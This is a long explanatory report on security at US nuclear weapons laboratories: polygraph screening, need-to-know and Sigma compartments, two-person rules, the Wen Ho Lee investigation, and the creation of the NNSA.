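One response is to treat a failed test as a reason to look further, and to test those people again. If the errors on the two tests were independent, a second strict test would cut the false alarms from 1,598 to about 256 and still flag six or seven of the spies. But the errors probably aren't independent, because someone who panics at the word "espionage" in one test is likely to panic in the next. Investigators would need other evidence to clear most of these people, and it is very hard to prove that someone is not a spy.

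The committee concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it for employee security screening.

### Does the test deter spies or draw out admissions?

Defenders of screening reasonably reply that a polygraph can be useful even if the charts are unreliable. A would-be spy may avoid a job that requires one. Others may admit to things in the interview before the test because they expect the machine to expose them.

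Decent evidence supports the second effect. In "bogus pipeline" experiments, researchers connect volunteers to a fake lie detector and tell them it works. Neal Roese and David Jamieson reviewed 31 of these studies in 1993 and found that volunteers tended to admit more embarrassing attitudes and behavior. Security agencies also report that polygraph interviews produce admissions they would not otherwise have obtained.

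But a volunteer who admits a prejudice risks far less than a spy who faces life in prison, and an agency's count of admissions doesn't show how many people would have made in an ordinary interview. The evidence on deterrence is even weaker, since nobody can count the spies who never applied. Both effects also depend on people believing that the polygraph works, and weapons scientists who have read the research are unlikely to believe that.

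Polygraphs can do harm if officials also believe in them, because a pass can make investigators less inclined to follow up other warning signs. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was spying for Moscow.

### How DOE narrowed the rule

After the council's report, DOE at first proposed to keep its polygraph program largely unchanged. Senators objected, and in September 2003 Deputy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow told a Senate committee that the department planned to cut mandatory screening to about 4,500 people.

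The final 2006 rule, Part 709 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, was narrower again. It ended general polygraph screening of applicants and of employees whom DOE had no specific cause to test. People with regular access to the most sensitive information now undergo a counterintelligence evaluation, which looks for foreign ties and other signs of spying. DOE can add a polygraph if the evaluation raises questions about those ties, if it is investigating a particular incident, or if another agency requires one for shared work. DOE also kept some random testing. Officials generally cannot take away a job or clearance solely because of a failed test.

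Part 709 also applies to some Human Reliability Program jobs, so the plutonium technician could still face a polygraph.

### Research since 2003

Later studies have not settled the argument about the polygraph's accuracy. In 2011 the American Polygraph Association, which represents examiners, reviewed the research and estimated that established techniques were about 87 percent accurate, excluding inconclusive tests. Charles Honts and colleagues analyzed 138 data sets in 2021 and concluded that the most common kind of test has practical value in criminal investigations.

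William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar disagreed in a 2019 update of the council's work, finding that the quality of the research had improved little and that the council's conclusions still held. One of the main problems is that many field studies rely on confessions to determine who was lying, but examiners usually press for a confession only after someone fails the test. A guilty person who passes is unlikely to be questioned again or to confess, so the mistake rarely enters the data and the test looks more accurate than it is.

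This dispute matters less for screening at the laboratories because even the accuracy the polygraph association claims would produce many false alarms. If the test correctly sorts 87 percent of both spies and innocent people, it would catch about nine of the ten spies among the council's 10,000 employees and wrongly fail about 1,300 others. Catching eight spies with no more than eight false alarms would require a test that wrongly fails only about one innocent person in 1,250, and no polygraph research comes close to showing that.

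## How is weapons data divided up, and when must two people act together?

DOE will probably clear a few people it shouldn't, however carefully it screens its employees. To limit the harm they can do, it gives each employee access to only some weapon data and does not let anyone work on a nuclear explosive alone.

### Why a Q clearance opens so little

DOE calls classified information about weapons "nuclear weapon data". It covers all Formerly Restricted Data and the part of Restricted Data that deals with weapons rather than other subjects such as reactor fuel. DOE's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) sets the rules for access. A Q clearance is high enough for all nuclear weapon data, so what a Q holder may read depends mostly on need-to-know.

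Suppose the Livermore physicist who works on simulation codes wants to read a report on an old warhead test. The colleague who holds the report must first verify the physicist's clearance and need-to-know. If the physicist is merely curious, the colleague should refuse, even if the two have neighboring offices and both hold Q clearances. Similarly, computer networks may hold weapon data only if their controls limit each item to people who need it.

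Need-to-know is a much less rigorous test than the clearance. A federal official grants the clearance after months of investigation, while a colleague may decide in a minute whether someone they have known for years needs the information. The order requires this check but gives no method for it. A spy assigned to a broad project could therefore read a great deal without breaking any rule.

### The Sigma categories

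DOE requires a further authorization, called a Sigma, for some weapon data. The Defense and Energy departments explained the system in a joint report in December 2000, available from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). They wanted to sort information by working group so that need-to-know would be easier to enforce.

Three categories are active:

| Category | What it covers | Who controls access |
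|---|---|---|
| Sigma 14 | Weaknesses that could let someone block the authorized use of a US weapon, or use one without authority | The site's use control coordinator |
| Sigma 15 | The design and function of the systems that prevent unauthorized use | The site's use control coordinator |
| Sigma 20 | "Crude, simple, or innovative" designs for improvised nuclear devices, and ways to make them | NNSA's Office of Nuclear Threat Science |

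"Use control" means the devices and procedures that let authorized forces fire a weapon promptly but stop or delay anyone else. Sigma 20 concerns terrorism. A terrorist group could not build a modern warhead but might build a cruder one, so a simple design may be more dangerous in its hands than a sophisticated one.

The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) requires two need-to-know judgments for Sigma 14 and 15. The first is general. The employee's job must involve this kind of information, and the site coordinator then approves the authorization. The employee then needs a specific need-to-know for each discussion or document. For Sigma 20, the head of the Office of Nuclear Threat Science decides whether disputed information belongs in the category. The same official chooses the sites that may do design-related work on improvised devices,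 under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Counterterrorism* (2026). Pentagon staff who want any Sigma information need the Department of Energy's approval, according to the Department of Defense (2020).

The public orders contain little about how access ends. An employee must have an "active" authorization and a current need, so someone who moves to another project should lose access. But the orders set no expiry date and leave the procedures to each site. If a site is slow to update its Sigma lists, people may keep access long after they stop needing it. The Human Reliability Program is stricter, because a certification lapses unless officials renew it every year.

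DOE has reduced the number of categories. A 2011 order abolished ten of them, on subjects ranging from stockpile numbers to the logistics of nuclear tests, and created Sigma 18 for complete weapon designs and the computer codes that designers use. In August 2026 DOE abolished Sigma 18 too. The Livermore physicist's codes probably fell into that category, and they now have only the ordinary protections of a clearance, need-to-know and network controls. A laboratory whose contract still includes the 2011 order must follow it until the contract changes.

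The new order gives no reason for dropping Sigma 18. Perhaps nearly every weapon designer needed the authorization, so it did little to separate them from one another. Even so, it is odd that information about a crude terrorist device has its own compartment when the complete design of a US warhead does not.

### The Defense Department's marking

The Defense Department, which the 2026 orders call the Department of War, uses the label Critical Nuclear Weapon Design Information for Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data that reveals how a bomb or warhead works or how its components are designed. The label excludes information about arming, fuzing and firing systems, parts that wear out, and the total amounts of nuclear material and explosive. These exclusions include the parts that military crews test and replace, so a crew can maintain a warhead without learning how it produces a nuclear explosion.

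The Sigma categories cover particular subjects, while the Defense Department's label covers weapon design in general. A Q clearance is high enough for information with this label. Under DOE's order, someone with a Top Secret clearance needs one briefing on Restricted Data and another on design information. DCSA's *CNWDI Brief*, which is guidance for contractors, also accepts a final Secret clearance. It forbids contractors to pass the information to a subcontractor without written approval.

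### Two people around explosives and plutonium

The strictest two-person rules apply to nuclear explosives. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026) requires two people to be present whenever no dual lock or equivalent system is protecting the explosive. Both must belong to the Human Reliability Program, have authorized access to the area, and understand the task and the safety and security rules. Each must also be in a position to notice a wrong act and respond to it.

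The rules are stricter when the weapon is most vulnerable, for example when its conventional high explosive is exposed. Nobody may then be alone within about six feet of it. Someone reads each step of the procedure aloud, and the pair carries it out and records it before going on. One of the pair may read only if both can step away from the weapon during the reading. Otherwise a third person must read. If work pauses, the pair may move back, but they must still be able to see anyone who approaches.

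For plutonium and other nuclear material, the Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-1194-2011* (2011) requires two authorized people who have "an unobstructed view of each other and/or the item(s)" and can detect unauthorized or incorrect procedures. Guards should not act as the second person for production work, because they have conflicting duties. Cameras and sensors can replace the second person if the site has tested them extensively and an alarm would bring a response before anyone reached the material.

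DOE reissued the standard in 2019, and its August 2026 security order now leaves more to each site. In that order, DOE requires "material surveillance" but does not specify that two people must do it, so how it works depends on each site's federally approved plan.

### Where data has no second person

Weapon data is usually not protected by a two-person rule. A Sigma 14 document must be in an approved safe or vault, or under the control of at least one authorized person with a need-to-know. An employee can therefore be alone with a description of a weapon's weaknesses, though not with the exposed weapon itself. None of DOE's three 2026 orders on weapon data requires a second person to be present when someone opens or copies a file. Sites can add their own rules, as Los Alamos did for removable disks after some went missing.

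Nuclear material accounts are an exception. When someone alters an original document in a way that could change the accounts, the 2011 standard requires a second authorized person to verify the change and sign. This makes sense because someone who steals plutonium might change the inventory to hide the loss.

The cost of staffing probably explains much of the difference. Technicians work on an explosive in a fixed sequence of steps, and a second person can follow each one. A physicist may open hundreds of files in a week and would need a full-time observer.

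### How much does a second person help?

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one person in 10,000 is malicious and that whether one partner is malicious has no bearing on whether the other is. The chance that both are malicious is then 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or one in 100 million.

That figure is far too reassuring, because a pair can also fail when only one member is malicious. Call the share of malicious people *p*, and let *m* be the chance that a partner who started out honest fails to stop a malicious one, for whatever reason. If two malicious people would always cooperate, the chance that a pair fails is:

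*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)*m*

| Chance that the honest partner fails (*m*) | Chance that the pair fails |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | about 1 in 5,600 |

If the honest partner fails even 1 percent of the time, the risk is about 200 times higher than the simple calculation gives. At a 50 percent failure rate, the pair is no safer than one person working alone, and above that it is less safe, because adding a second person roughly doubles the chance that somebody malicious is present. The calculation leaves out the partner's value in deterring attempts and catching honest mistakes.

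The true value of *p* is unknown, and in some workplaces it may be higher than managers like to think. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) reports that insiders commit a large fraction of thefts from heavily guarded non-nuclear facilities.

One of several things that could make *m* large is that a malicious employee may recruit a partner, and friends are the obvious candidates. John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling code material to Moscow in the late 1960s, later recruited his brother, his son and a friend. Laboratories can make such recruitment harder by assigning partners instead of letting people choose their own.

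Habit is probably a more common problem. Someone who has watched the same operation go well 500 times may stop paying close attention. The rule about reading each step aloud helps because it gives both people something to check. Deference is harder to fix. A new technician may see a senior engineer skip a step and assume the engineer has a good reason. DOE makes both people responsible for the safety of the work, but that may not be enough to make the technician speak up.

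The partner also may not understand what is happening. DOE requires technical knowledge for explosives work, and its 2011 standard counts visual surveillance as effective only if the observer can recognize a wrong act and report it in time. Computer work is much harder to follow. A colleague watching a programmer type may be unable to tell whether a command copies one file or 10,000, and *m* could easily exceed 50 percent. Two-person rules for AI models would face the same difficulty. Having the second person approve a written request, which the computer system then carries out exactly, would probably work better than having them watch the programmer.

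### What these controls cost

Two-person control at least doubles the staff time a job takes, which is easy to justify for a nuclear explosive. A three-hour job on an exposed explosive takes six hours of certified staff time, or nine if a third person has to read the procedure.

The drawbacks of compartments are harder to see. Each request for information takes time, and a scientist may never ask for a useful result because they don't know it exists. Errors may also go unnoticed longer when fewer people can check the work.

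The Manhattan Project came close to a serious accident for this reason. According to the physicist Richard Feynman, a visiting Los Alamos scientist, Emilio Segrè, noticed that staff at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were storing uranium solution in dangerous quantities. The staff did not know enough about the bomb to realize that water slows neutrons, so a chain reaction needs much less uranium. The Army had wanted to keep such information from the plant, but it let Feynman go and explain the danger.

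The best-known official criticism of compartments came in 2004, when the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks faulted excessive compartmentation between intelligence agencies. It argued that need-to-know rules wrongly assume officials can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. This applies to weapons research too, since a designer can't always predict whose expertise will solve a problem. But the commission was concerned with agencies that failed to combine clues about an attack, and the benefits of sharing a complete warhead design more widely are less obvious. There is little public evidence on how much compartments delay work or raise costs at the weapons laboratories.

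Compartments can also make a spy harder to notice. If an employee asks for one document from each of six projects, each custodian sees a single reasonable request, and only someone who sees all six would wonder why one person needs them. DOE's order partly addresses this by requiring each site's security authority to confirm that employees have a need-to-know for every category they can enter. That office can then see what people are allowed to open, but it would need computer records from all six projects to learn what they actually opened.

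Those records are useful only if they reach someone who can act on them. GAO found in 2023 that DOE's insider threat program was not fully working, partly because DOE had divided the work between its security and counterintelligence offices, which reported to the Secretary separately.

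## What did Wen Ho Lee do, and what did the investigation get wrong?

In 1993 and 1994 Wen Ho Lee, a scientist in the weapon design division at Los Alamos, copied a large collection of nuclear weapons codes onto portable tapes. A monitoring program flagged his file transfers in August 1993, but nobody asked him about them. The FBI later investigated him for almost three years as a suspected Chinese spy without searching his computer, and discovered the copying only after the laboratory had fired him. Lee eventually admitted mishandling the data. The government never charged him with giving anything to another country.

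### How the W88 inquiry settled on Lee

The W88 is a warhead for the Trident II submarine missile. In 1995 American scientists began to worry that China's nuclear weapons were improving surprisingly fast. That summer a Chinese national gave the US government a cache of documents, including a 74-page paper from 1988 with details of the W88 and other American warheads. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent this person, but analysts still concluded that the paper contained real US design information.

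China had therefore obtained some secrets, but how it got them was much less clear. A single well-placed person might have handed over the W88 design, or China might have collected scattered facts about several warheads, which could have come from many people at many sites. According to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001), DOE's inquiry adopted the single-spy theory, although the scientists advising it did not all agree.

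DOE sent the FBI a 41-page report in May 1996. It listed twelve people and called Lee and his wife Sylvia, a former computer technician at Los Alamos, "the most logical suspects". The report added that others might be responsible and that the FBI should investigate further. The FBI opened a full investigation of the Lees two days later and hardly looked at anyone else. Agents later learned that around 250 people a year had access to the W88 information.

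Lee was born in Taiwan and became a US citizen in 1974. The FBI already had reasons to suspect him. In 1982 a wiretap recorded him calling a former Livermore scientist whom the FBI suspected of passing secrets to China. Lee said he could find out who had informed on the man, and later denied the call until agents confronted him. He also admitted sending Taiwan unclassified papers that he should have cleared with DOE first. The FBI nevertheless used Lee's help against the Livermore scientist, gave Lee a polygraph that it considered satisfactory, and closed the case in 1984.

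In 1994, a senior Chinese weapons scientist visiting Los Alamos turned out to know Lee well. DOE rules required Lee to report having met him, but Lee never had, and an informant said Lee had helped China with computer codes. The FBI opened a preliminary inquiry but put it on hold in November 1995 to wait for DOE's findings on the W88 warhead. When agents resumed, they focused on the warhead and neglected the codes. This was probably the most damaging effect of the W88 theory, because the allegation about codes pointed to Lee's computer, where the evidence was.

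### The refused surveillance request

In 1997 the FBI asked the Justice Department to seek a surveillance order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). A special court grants these orders if there is probable cause to believe that the target is an agent of a foreign power, which requires much less evidence than a conviction. On August 12 a department lawyer declined to send the request to the court. He said the FBI hadn't shown that the Lees were the ones who passed the W88 information, and had little evidence that they were spying at the time. The FBI appealed to Attorney General Janet Reno, who delegated the matter to an official who had never handled a FISA request. That official also turned it down.

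The Justice Department later asked Randy Bellows, a federal prosecutor, to lead a review of the case. Bellows and the Senate subcommittee concluded that the request met the legal standard. The subcommittee added that the court approved about 800 requests a year and that officials couldn't remember it ever rejecting one. This suggests the court would have approved the request, but it is weak evidence that approval was deserved.

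Reno still thought in 1999 that the evidence was too thin. It included a payment to a Hong Kong travel agent, which the FBI thought might have covered an unreported trip to Beijing. The request also wrongly stated that the FBI had not used Lee's help in the 1980s. Sylvia Lee's friendships with visiting Chinese scientists counted against the couple too, although she had spent years reporting to the FBI on such visitors.

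In August and October 1997, FBI Director Louis Freeh told DOE's leaders that the investigation no longer required Lee to keep his access to secrets, but they left him in place for another 14 months. FBI headquarters also took four months to send its Albuquerque office a list of 15 further steps, and Albuquerque took almost 11 months to reply.

One of the few steps investigators carried out was a sting in August 1998. An agent posing as a Chinese official telephoned Lee and asked to meet. Lee agreed, then called back ten minutes later to cancel, mentioning the laboratory's rule about reporting such meetings. The next day he accepted a pager number. His wife told a friend about the calls, and the friend told security. When officials questioned Lee, he left out the pager number. His behavior was about as consistent with being a cautious spy as with being a nervous man who disliked talking to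 security officers.

Congress responded to these failures with the Counterintelligence Reform Act of 2000. The Attorney General must now explain in writing why a FISA request from the FBI director falls short, and the FBI must notify an agency in writing when it opens a full espionage investigation there.

### How Lee copied the codes

Los Alamos kept classified and unclassified files on separate parts of one storage system, and a marking on each classified file was supposed to stop it from moving to the open part. The Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report* (2000), the product of Bellows's review, and the court record describe how Lee got around this:

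1. He gathered files on the secure side and bundled them into large archive files.
2. He removed the classified markings that would have blocked a transfer.
3. He used a machine whose only function was to reassign files from the secure part to the open part.
4. He copied the files from the open network onto tape cartridges, using a colleague's workstation outside the weapon design division.

Lee created 19 archive files in this way and put 17 of them on nine tapes. The laboratory then physically separated the two systems, which closed that route. But its computer staff also installed a tape drive on Lee's classified computer. In 1997, when he was already the main suspect in an espionage investigation, he copied a current weapon design code and related files directly onto a tenth tape.

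The files came to more than 800 megabytes, or about 400,000 pages. According to *Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000), the downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 days, so it was clearly deliberate. The FBI recovered some of the tapes, but seven were missing. Just before his plea, Lee revealed that he had also made copies, so there could be 14 or more.

The collection had three main parts. Source codes simulated the physics of a thermonuclear explosion. Data files described how materials behave at extreme pressures and temperatures. "Input decks" gave the shapes and materials of actual devices, and prosecutors compared them to electronic blueprints.

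The copies on the open network may have been as dangerous as the tapes, which received most of the attention. Until early 1999, anyone with Lee's user number and password could reach those copies over the internet. Lee logged in from Taiwan in 1998 and transferred two unclassified files from one of the archives. The FBI could not tell from the logs whether he or anyone else had taken classified files the same way. Proof that Lee destroyed every tape would therefore not show that the data stayed secret.

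The monitoring program that flagged Lee in 1993 compared each person's computer use with their past habits. It produced thousands of reports a year, and one investigator had to follow up on all of them. Many scientists were moving files at the time because the laboratory was preparing to split its storage system, so the staff assumed Lee was moving his for the same reason.

DOE later told senators that about 180 users a week crossed the program's thresholds. Interviewing all of them would have been a huge job. But from 1994 onward, someone could have compared the weekly list with the short list of employees under investigation, as the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight suggested. The program flagged Lee again in 1997, but the FBI did not learn of either alert until April 1999.

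### Why the FBI did not search his computer

The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches where a person has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Courts ask whether the person actually expected privacy and whether society would accept that expectation as reasonable. For government employees, the answer depends heavily on the rules and practices of their workplace.

The Attorney General's Review Team concluded that the FBI could have searched Lee's computer files without a warrant in 1996, and probably in 1994. Los Alamos had told employees in booklets and password paperwork that it could audit their files. On April 19, 1995, Lee signed forms for his division's networks that warned of monitoring and treated use of the system as consent to it. By November 1996, warning banners also appeared when he logged on.

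The FBI's Albuquerque office asked for legal advice in November 1996 but received it without the exceptions. A senior FBI lawyer recalled saying that agents needed a warrant unless the computer displayed a banner or Lee had signed a waiver. The lawyer who consulted him passed on only the exception for banners. A supervisor at headquarters then told the Albuquerque office that it needed a FISA order, without mentioning either exception.

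The FBI's Albuquerque office had meanwhile collected laboratory documents warning employees about monitoring. An agent promised to send them to headquarters but, by his own account, "got distracted". A laboratory official also showed an agent that no banner appeared when he opened his email. Only the email program was shown to lack a banner, but the demonstration led the FBI to believe that the computers had none either. Nobody asked whether Lee had signed any forms about monitoring, and his signed forms were in a binder in his own division.

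The agents' strategy made these mistakes harder to correct. They were counting on a FISA order and did not want to alert Lee, so they avoided detailed conversations with the people who understood the laboratory's computers. They also avoided the Justice Department's computer crime lawyers, who would routinely have asked about waivers. In May 1997, less than a month after Lee made his tenth tape, an agent asked a contact whether Lee was sophisticated enough to copy data from a mainframe to a disk.

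A search in 1996 would have uncovered most of what the FBI found in 1999, and could have prevented Lee from making the tenth tape. But he had made the first nine two years earlier, so it would have been too late to be sure that nobody else had seen them. A search in the spring of 1994 might have caught him while he was still moving files. Lee gave his consent when agents finally searched the computer in March 1999.

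### The polygraphs and the firing

By December 1998 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox was preparing a report on China's acquisition of American technology. DOE expected criticism and wanted to act. The FBI wanted more time to prepare before confronting Lee, but on December 23 DOE had a private contractor give him a polygraph.

The contractor's polygraph examiners decided that Lee had not been deceptive. Neither DOE's own quality reviewer nor the Defense Department's polygraph institute could confirm this. FBI examiners thought Lee had either failed or produced an inconclusive result. CBS then reported that Richard Keifer, a former head of the FBI's polygraph program, had found the scores "crystal clear" in Lee's favor. Keifer later told senators that he had been describing the examiners' scores, and that the charts themselves were inconclusive. He and another expert also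 criticized the questions, so the test probably gave no useful evidence either way.

The FBI relied on Lee's supposed pass on the polygraph anyway. On January 22, 1999, the head of its Albuquerque office wrote that Lee did not appear to have leaked the W88 information. DOE had suspended Lee's access to the design division, but neither agency watched what he did next. He tried to get back into the division at 9:36 on the evening of the polygraph and again at 3:31 the next morning, Christmas Eve. He had made almost 20 attempts by February 10, and sometimes got in by following colleagues through the door.

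Lee later told investigators that the tapes were in his office on the day of the polygraph and that he destroyed them afterwards. In January and February he deleted classified files from the open network and asked the computer help desk why the deleted files weren't disappearing. He failed an FBI polygraph on February 10 and deleted more files within two hours of hearing the result. The FBI waited nearly three more weeks before asking to search his office.

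In early March the *New York Times* reported that China had stolen warhead secrets from Los Alamos. An FBI agent interviewing Lee on March 7 reminded him that Julius and Ethel Rosenberg had refused to cooperate in an atomic espionage case, and said, "They electrocuted them, Wen Ho." Freeh later conceded that this was inappropriate. Lee did not confess, and the laboratory fired him the next day. The outcry that followed helped persuade Congress to create the NNSA.

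### How dangerous were the tapes?

About two weeks after the firing, investigators examined a notebook from Lee's office and found a printed list of his files on the open network. Weapons scientists recognized the file names and recovered the deleted files from backups. On December 10, 1999, a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts. None alleged that he had passed secrets to anyone, but the charges under the Atomic Energy Act required proof that he meant to harm the United States or help another country. Judge James Parker noted that the prosecution had only circumstantial evidence of that intent.

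To keep Lee in jail before trial, prosecutors called Stephen Younger, who ran the nuclear weapons program at Los Alamos. He testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" if someone who knew how to use them got hold of them. Parker denied bail. Lee spent most of his time alone in a cell, and at first could see his family for only one hour a week, with an FBI agent present. Guards shackled him even during exercise until July 2000.

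In August 2000 the defense challenged Younger's account. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, disputed the government's description of the files, and the weapon designer John Richter testified that 99 percent of the information was unclassified. Richter later told senators he had meant only the codes, not the data on materials. He still thought losing the tapes would be "marginally harmful, at worst". Paul Robinson, the president of Sandia, disagreed. He pointed out that Lee had arranged the files so that each code would find the data it needed to run.

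The two sides also disagreed about the files' markings. When Lee copied the files, they were labeled "Protect as Restricted Data", which DOE used for large volumes of computer output that nobody could readily sort into classified and unclassified. Officials later classified the material as Secret, not Top Secret, and Robinson agreed under questioning that employees could send Secret files by registered mail.

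A weapon code was classified regardless of the label, because Restricted Data is "born classified". The label was more relevant to Lee's intent, since copying a file with a vague handling label is less brazen than copying one marked Secret. But Lee had to defeat a safeguard to move the files.

A technical expert helping the FBI had given a more moderate assessment in April 1999, saying that the files would not be enough to build or duplicate an American weapon but could save another country years of research. This assessment is probably closest to the truth. A thief would still need plutonium or enriched uranium, factories and skilled designers, but a country that already had them could learn a great deal from tested designs.

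### The plea and the apology

The prosecution's position weakened quickly that August. The FBI's lead agent admitted giving incorrect testimony about what Lee had told a colleague when asking to use the colleague's computer. Parker also ruled that certain secret details were relevant to the defense, including alleged flaws in the codes. Prosecutors could offer unclassified substitutes, but if Parker rejected those, the government might have to reveal weapon secrets in court or drop charges. On August 24 Parker ordered Lee's release, but an appeals court put the order on hold.

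On September 13 Lee pleaded guilty to one felony count of unlawfully retaining national defense information. Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served, and Lee agreed to answer questions about the tapes under oath and take another polygraph. Parker apologized from the bench, telling Lee, "I feel I was led astray last December by the Executive Branch."

Reno and Freeh said they stood by all 59 counts and had accepted the plea mainly to learn what had happened to the tapes. They said they could not have had the same deal before the indictment because Lee had set unacceptable conditions on cooperating. The Senate subcommittee thought the government could very likely have settled much sooner. On the morning of the arrest, Lee's lawyer had offered to have Lee take a polygraph about the tapes.

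The subcommittee agreed that the files were highly sensitive and that the plea was sensible, but it found no good justification for the jail conditions. Prosecutors had said in court that Lee might tell a foreign government where the tapes were, a claim that is hard to reconcile with how officials acted. They knew about the tapes by June 1999, left him free until December, and never sought to monitor his communications.

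Lee said he had made the tapes as backups, but the FBI never found the missing ones or confirmed what happened to them. His explanation is possible, though it does not account well for the secrecy or the deletions. He might also have wanted the codes for a future job, since investigators found letters on his computer seeking work overseas. Neither explanation involves espionage, and by September 1999 the FBI was looking beyond him for the source of the W88 leak.

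### Which agency was most at fault?

The Attorney General's Review Team, led by Bellows, called the FBI's work before 1999 "a paradigm of how not to manage" an important counterintelligence case. It also harshly criticized DOE, finding that misleading statements in DOE's 1996 report had encouraged the FBI to concentrate on the Lees and that the FBI had failed to check those statements. But Bellows did not review the criminal investigation after March 1999, so his findings neither support nor discredit the decision to prosecute.

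Senators Fred Thompson and Joseph Lieberman had reached a similar conclusion in August 1999, blaming DOE, the FBI and the Justice Department. The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight was less critical of DOE's 1996 report, arguing that it contained enough warnings and that the FBI should have treated it as a starting point. Reno and Freeh, however, had cited flaws in the report when they widened the W88 investigation in 1999.

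The subcommittee has the better argument. DOE had limited legal powers to investigate and had asked the FBI to take over. The FBI also had the 1994 allegation about codes, which did not depend on DOE's theory.

### Did investigators single Lee out because he was Chinese American?

Robert Vrooman, who headed counterintelligence at Los Alamos until 1998, swore that DOE had focused on Lee because he was ethnically Chinese and had ignored white employees with similar foreign contacts. A 1995 DOE plan for the inquiry gives this some support. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2001), which was highly critical of the investigation, the plan proposed "to identify those US citizens, of Chinese heritage" who had worked on the design. An FBI agent also wrote in a 1999 search warrant application that Chinese intelligence "virtually always" targeted ethnic Chinese people overseas.

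Bellows saw the 1995 plan but concluded that racism was not among the investigation's problems. He thought the plan reflected China's own recruiting methods. Gehrke (2001), in *Lee Not Targeted Due to Race, According to Attorney General's Review*, reported that Bellows's conclusion contradicted two other government investigators. Bellows finished his report in May 2000, before two former officials gave sworn statements alleging bias.

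The Senate subcommittee also rejected the charge. DOE's list of suspects included white employees, and Lee's own conduct in 1982 and 1994 had drawn suspicion. Vrooman could not produce documents to support his claim, and he had once named Lee as a possible suspect. DOE had also disciplined Vrooman over the failure to remove Lee's access, which gave him a motive to criticize the case.

The subcommittee considered it acceptable to believe that China tries to recruit Chinese Americans, but not to believe that Chinese Americans are more likely to agree. This distinction matters less in practice, because either belief makes an innocent Chinese American more likely to come under suspicion. And if investigators look mainly at Chinese Americans, the spies they catch will mostly be Chinese American, which will seem to confirm that they were looking in the right place.

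Lee's ethnicity probably helped shape the early W88 inquiry, but it was not the only reason for suspecting him. Whether it affected the decision to prosecute is harder to judge. Lee's lawyers asked for government records to show that prosecutors had spared others who did similar things. His supporters often mentioned John Deutch, a former CIA director who had kept classified files on home computers and whom the Justice Department had declined to prosecute. Deutch had not secretly assembled a library of weapon codes, so the comparison is imperfect. Lee pleaded guilty shortly before the government had to give the judge a large volume of material on the question, and no court ever ruled on it.

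The case damaged the laboratories' reputation among Asian American scientists. In 2000 two academic groups, the Association for Asian American Studies and Asian Pacific Americans in Higher Education, urged these scientists not to apply for jobs there. The *New York Times* reported that July that Asian and Asian American researchers were avoiding the weapons laboratories, especially Los Alamos. The effect of Lee's treatment is difficult to separate from other causes, because the laboratories were also introducing polygraphs and competing with technology companies for staff during a boom.

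A DOE review found that the department could improve its treatment of ethnic minorities. In 2001 its inspector general examined several security processes and found no support for claims of unfair treatment based on national origin. But scientists choosing an employer had also seen the government jail Lee for nine months and then release him with an apology from the judge. In 2006 the government and five news organizations paid Lee about $1.6 million to settle his lawsuit over leaks to the press.

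## Why did Congress create the NNSA, and did it improve security?

In 1999 Congress put the nuclear weapons program under a new agency, the NNSA, because it no longer trusted DOE to protect weapon secrets. But it left the agency inside the department, and people have argued ever since about who is in charge of what. Later reviews found duplicated staff and unclear responsibility, but they contain much less about whether the secrets are safer.

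### What alarmed Congress

The Wen Ho Lee case was the third publicly reported case of suspected Chinese spying on the weapons laboratories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. In the first, Livermore dismissed a scientist over the suspected loss of neutron bomb data, but prosecutors never had enough evidence to charge him. In the second, Peter Lee, who had worked at Los Alamos, admitted in 1997 that in 1985 he had told Chinese scientists about classified laser research. He spent a year in a halfway house.

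Representative Cox's House committee published its findings on May 25, 1999. It reported that China had stolen classified information on the W88 and six other American warheads. US intelligence agencies had been more cautious a month earlier, concluding that China had obtained warhead secrets by espionage and that this had "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons. President Clinton pointed out that China had fewer than two dozen long-range nuclear weapons, while the United States had over 6,000. These statements are compatible, since a stolen design may help a country for decades without immediately changing the balance of forces.

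The Cox committee made the issue impossible to ignore, but it could not show how most of the information had got out. Its report therefore made a stronger case for improving security than for any particular reform.

### The Rudman panel's diagnosis

In March 1999 President Clinton asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside intelligence advisers, to examine security at the laboratories. Its chairman, the former senator Warren Rudman, led a panel of four that included the physicist Sidney Drell and a former deputy director of the National Security Agency. They interviewed more than 100 people in 90 days and visited five sites. The board published its report, *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, in June (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999).

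The panel thought fairly well of the fences and guards. It found the worst weaknesses in the measures meant to stop insiders:

- Background investigations could take years, and the backlog ran to tens of thousands of cases.
- Laboratories periodically declared thousands of classified documents lost.
- Some counterintelligence officers worked only part-time and had little experience.
- Foreign scientists on temporary assignment sometimes supervised employees who held clearances.

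Many of these problems had survived more than two decades of critical reports. The panel blamed DOE's management, calling the department "a dysfunctional bureaucracy that has proven it is incapable of reforming itself." DOE had had nine secretaries in 22 years, so officials who disliked a reform could wait for its sponsor to leave. A task force recommended security reforms in 1990, but they faded after the next administration arrived. A deputy secretary drew up more reforms in 1996, but the department dropped them after he left. When President Clinton ordered changes in February 1998, DOE staff disputed and delayed them.

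Responsibility was also spread across too many offices. Sandia dealt with an area office of about 55 federal employees, which reported to an Albuquerque office of about 1,300. Several headquarters offices also monitored Sandia's work. By contrast, the National Reconnaissance Office, which buys and runs spy satellites, used about 250 contract officers to manage more than 1,000 contracts. Its program managers were also accountable for their programs' security, and a contractor that fell short could lose part of its fee.

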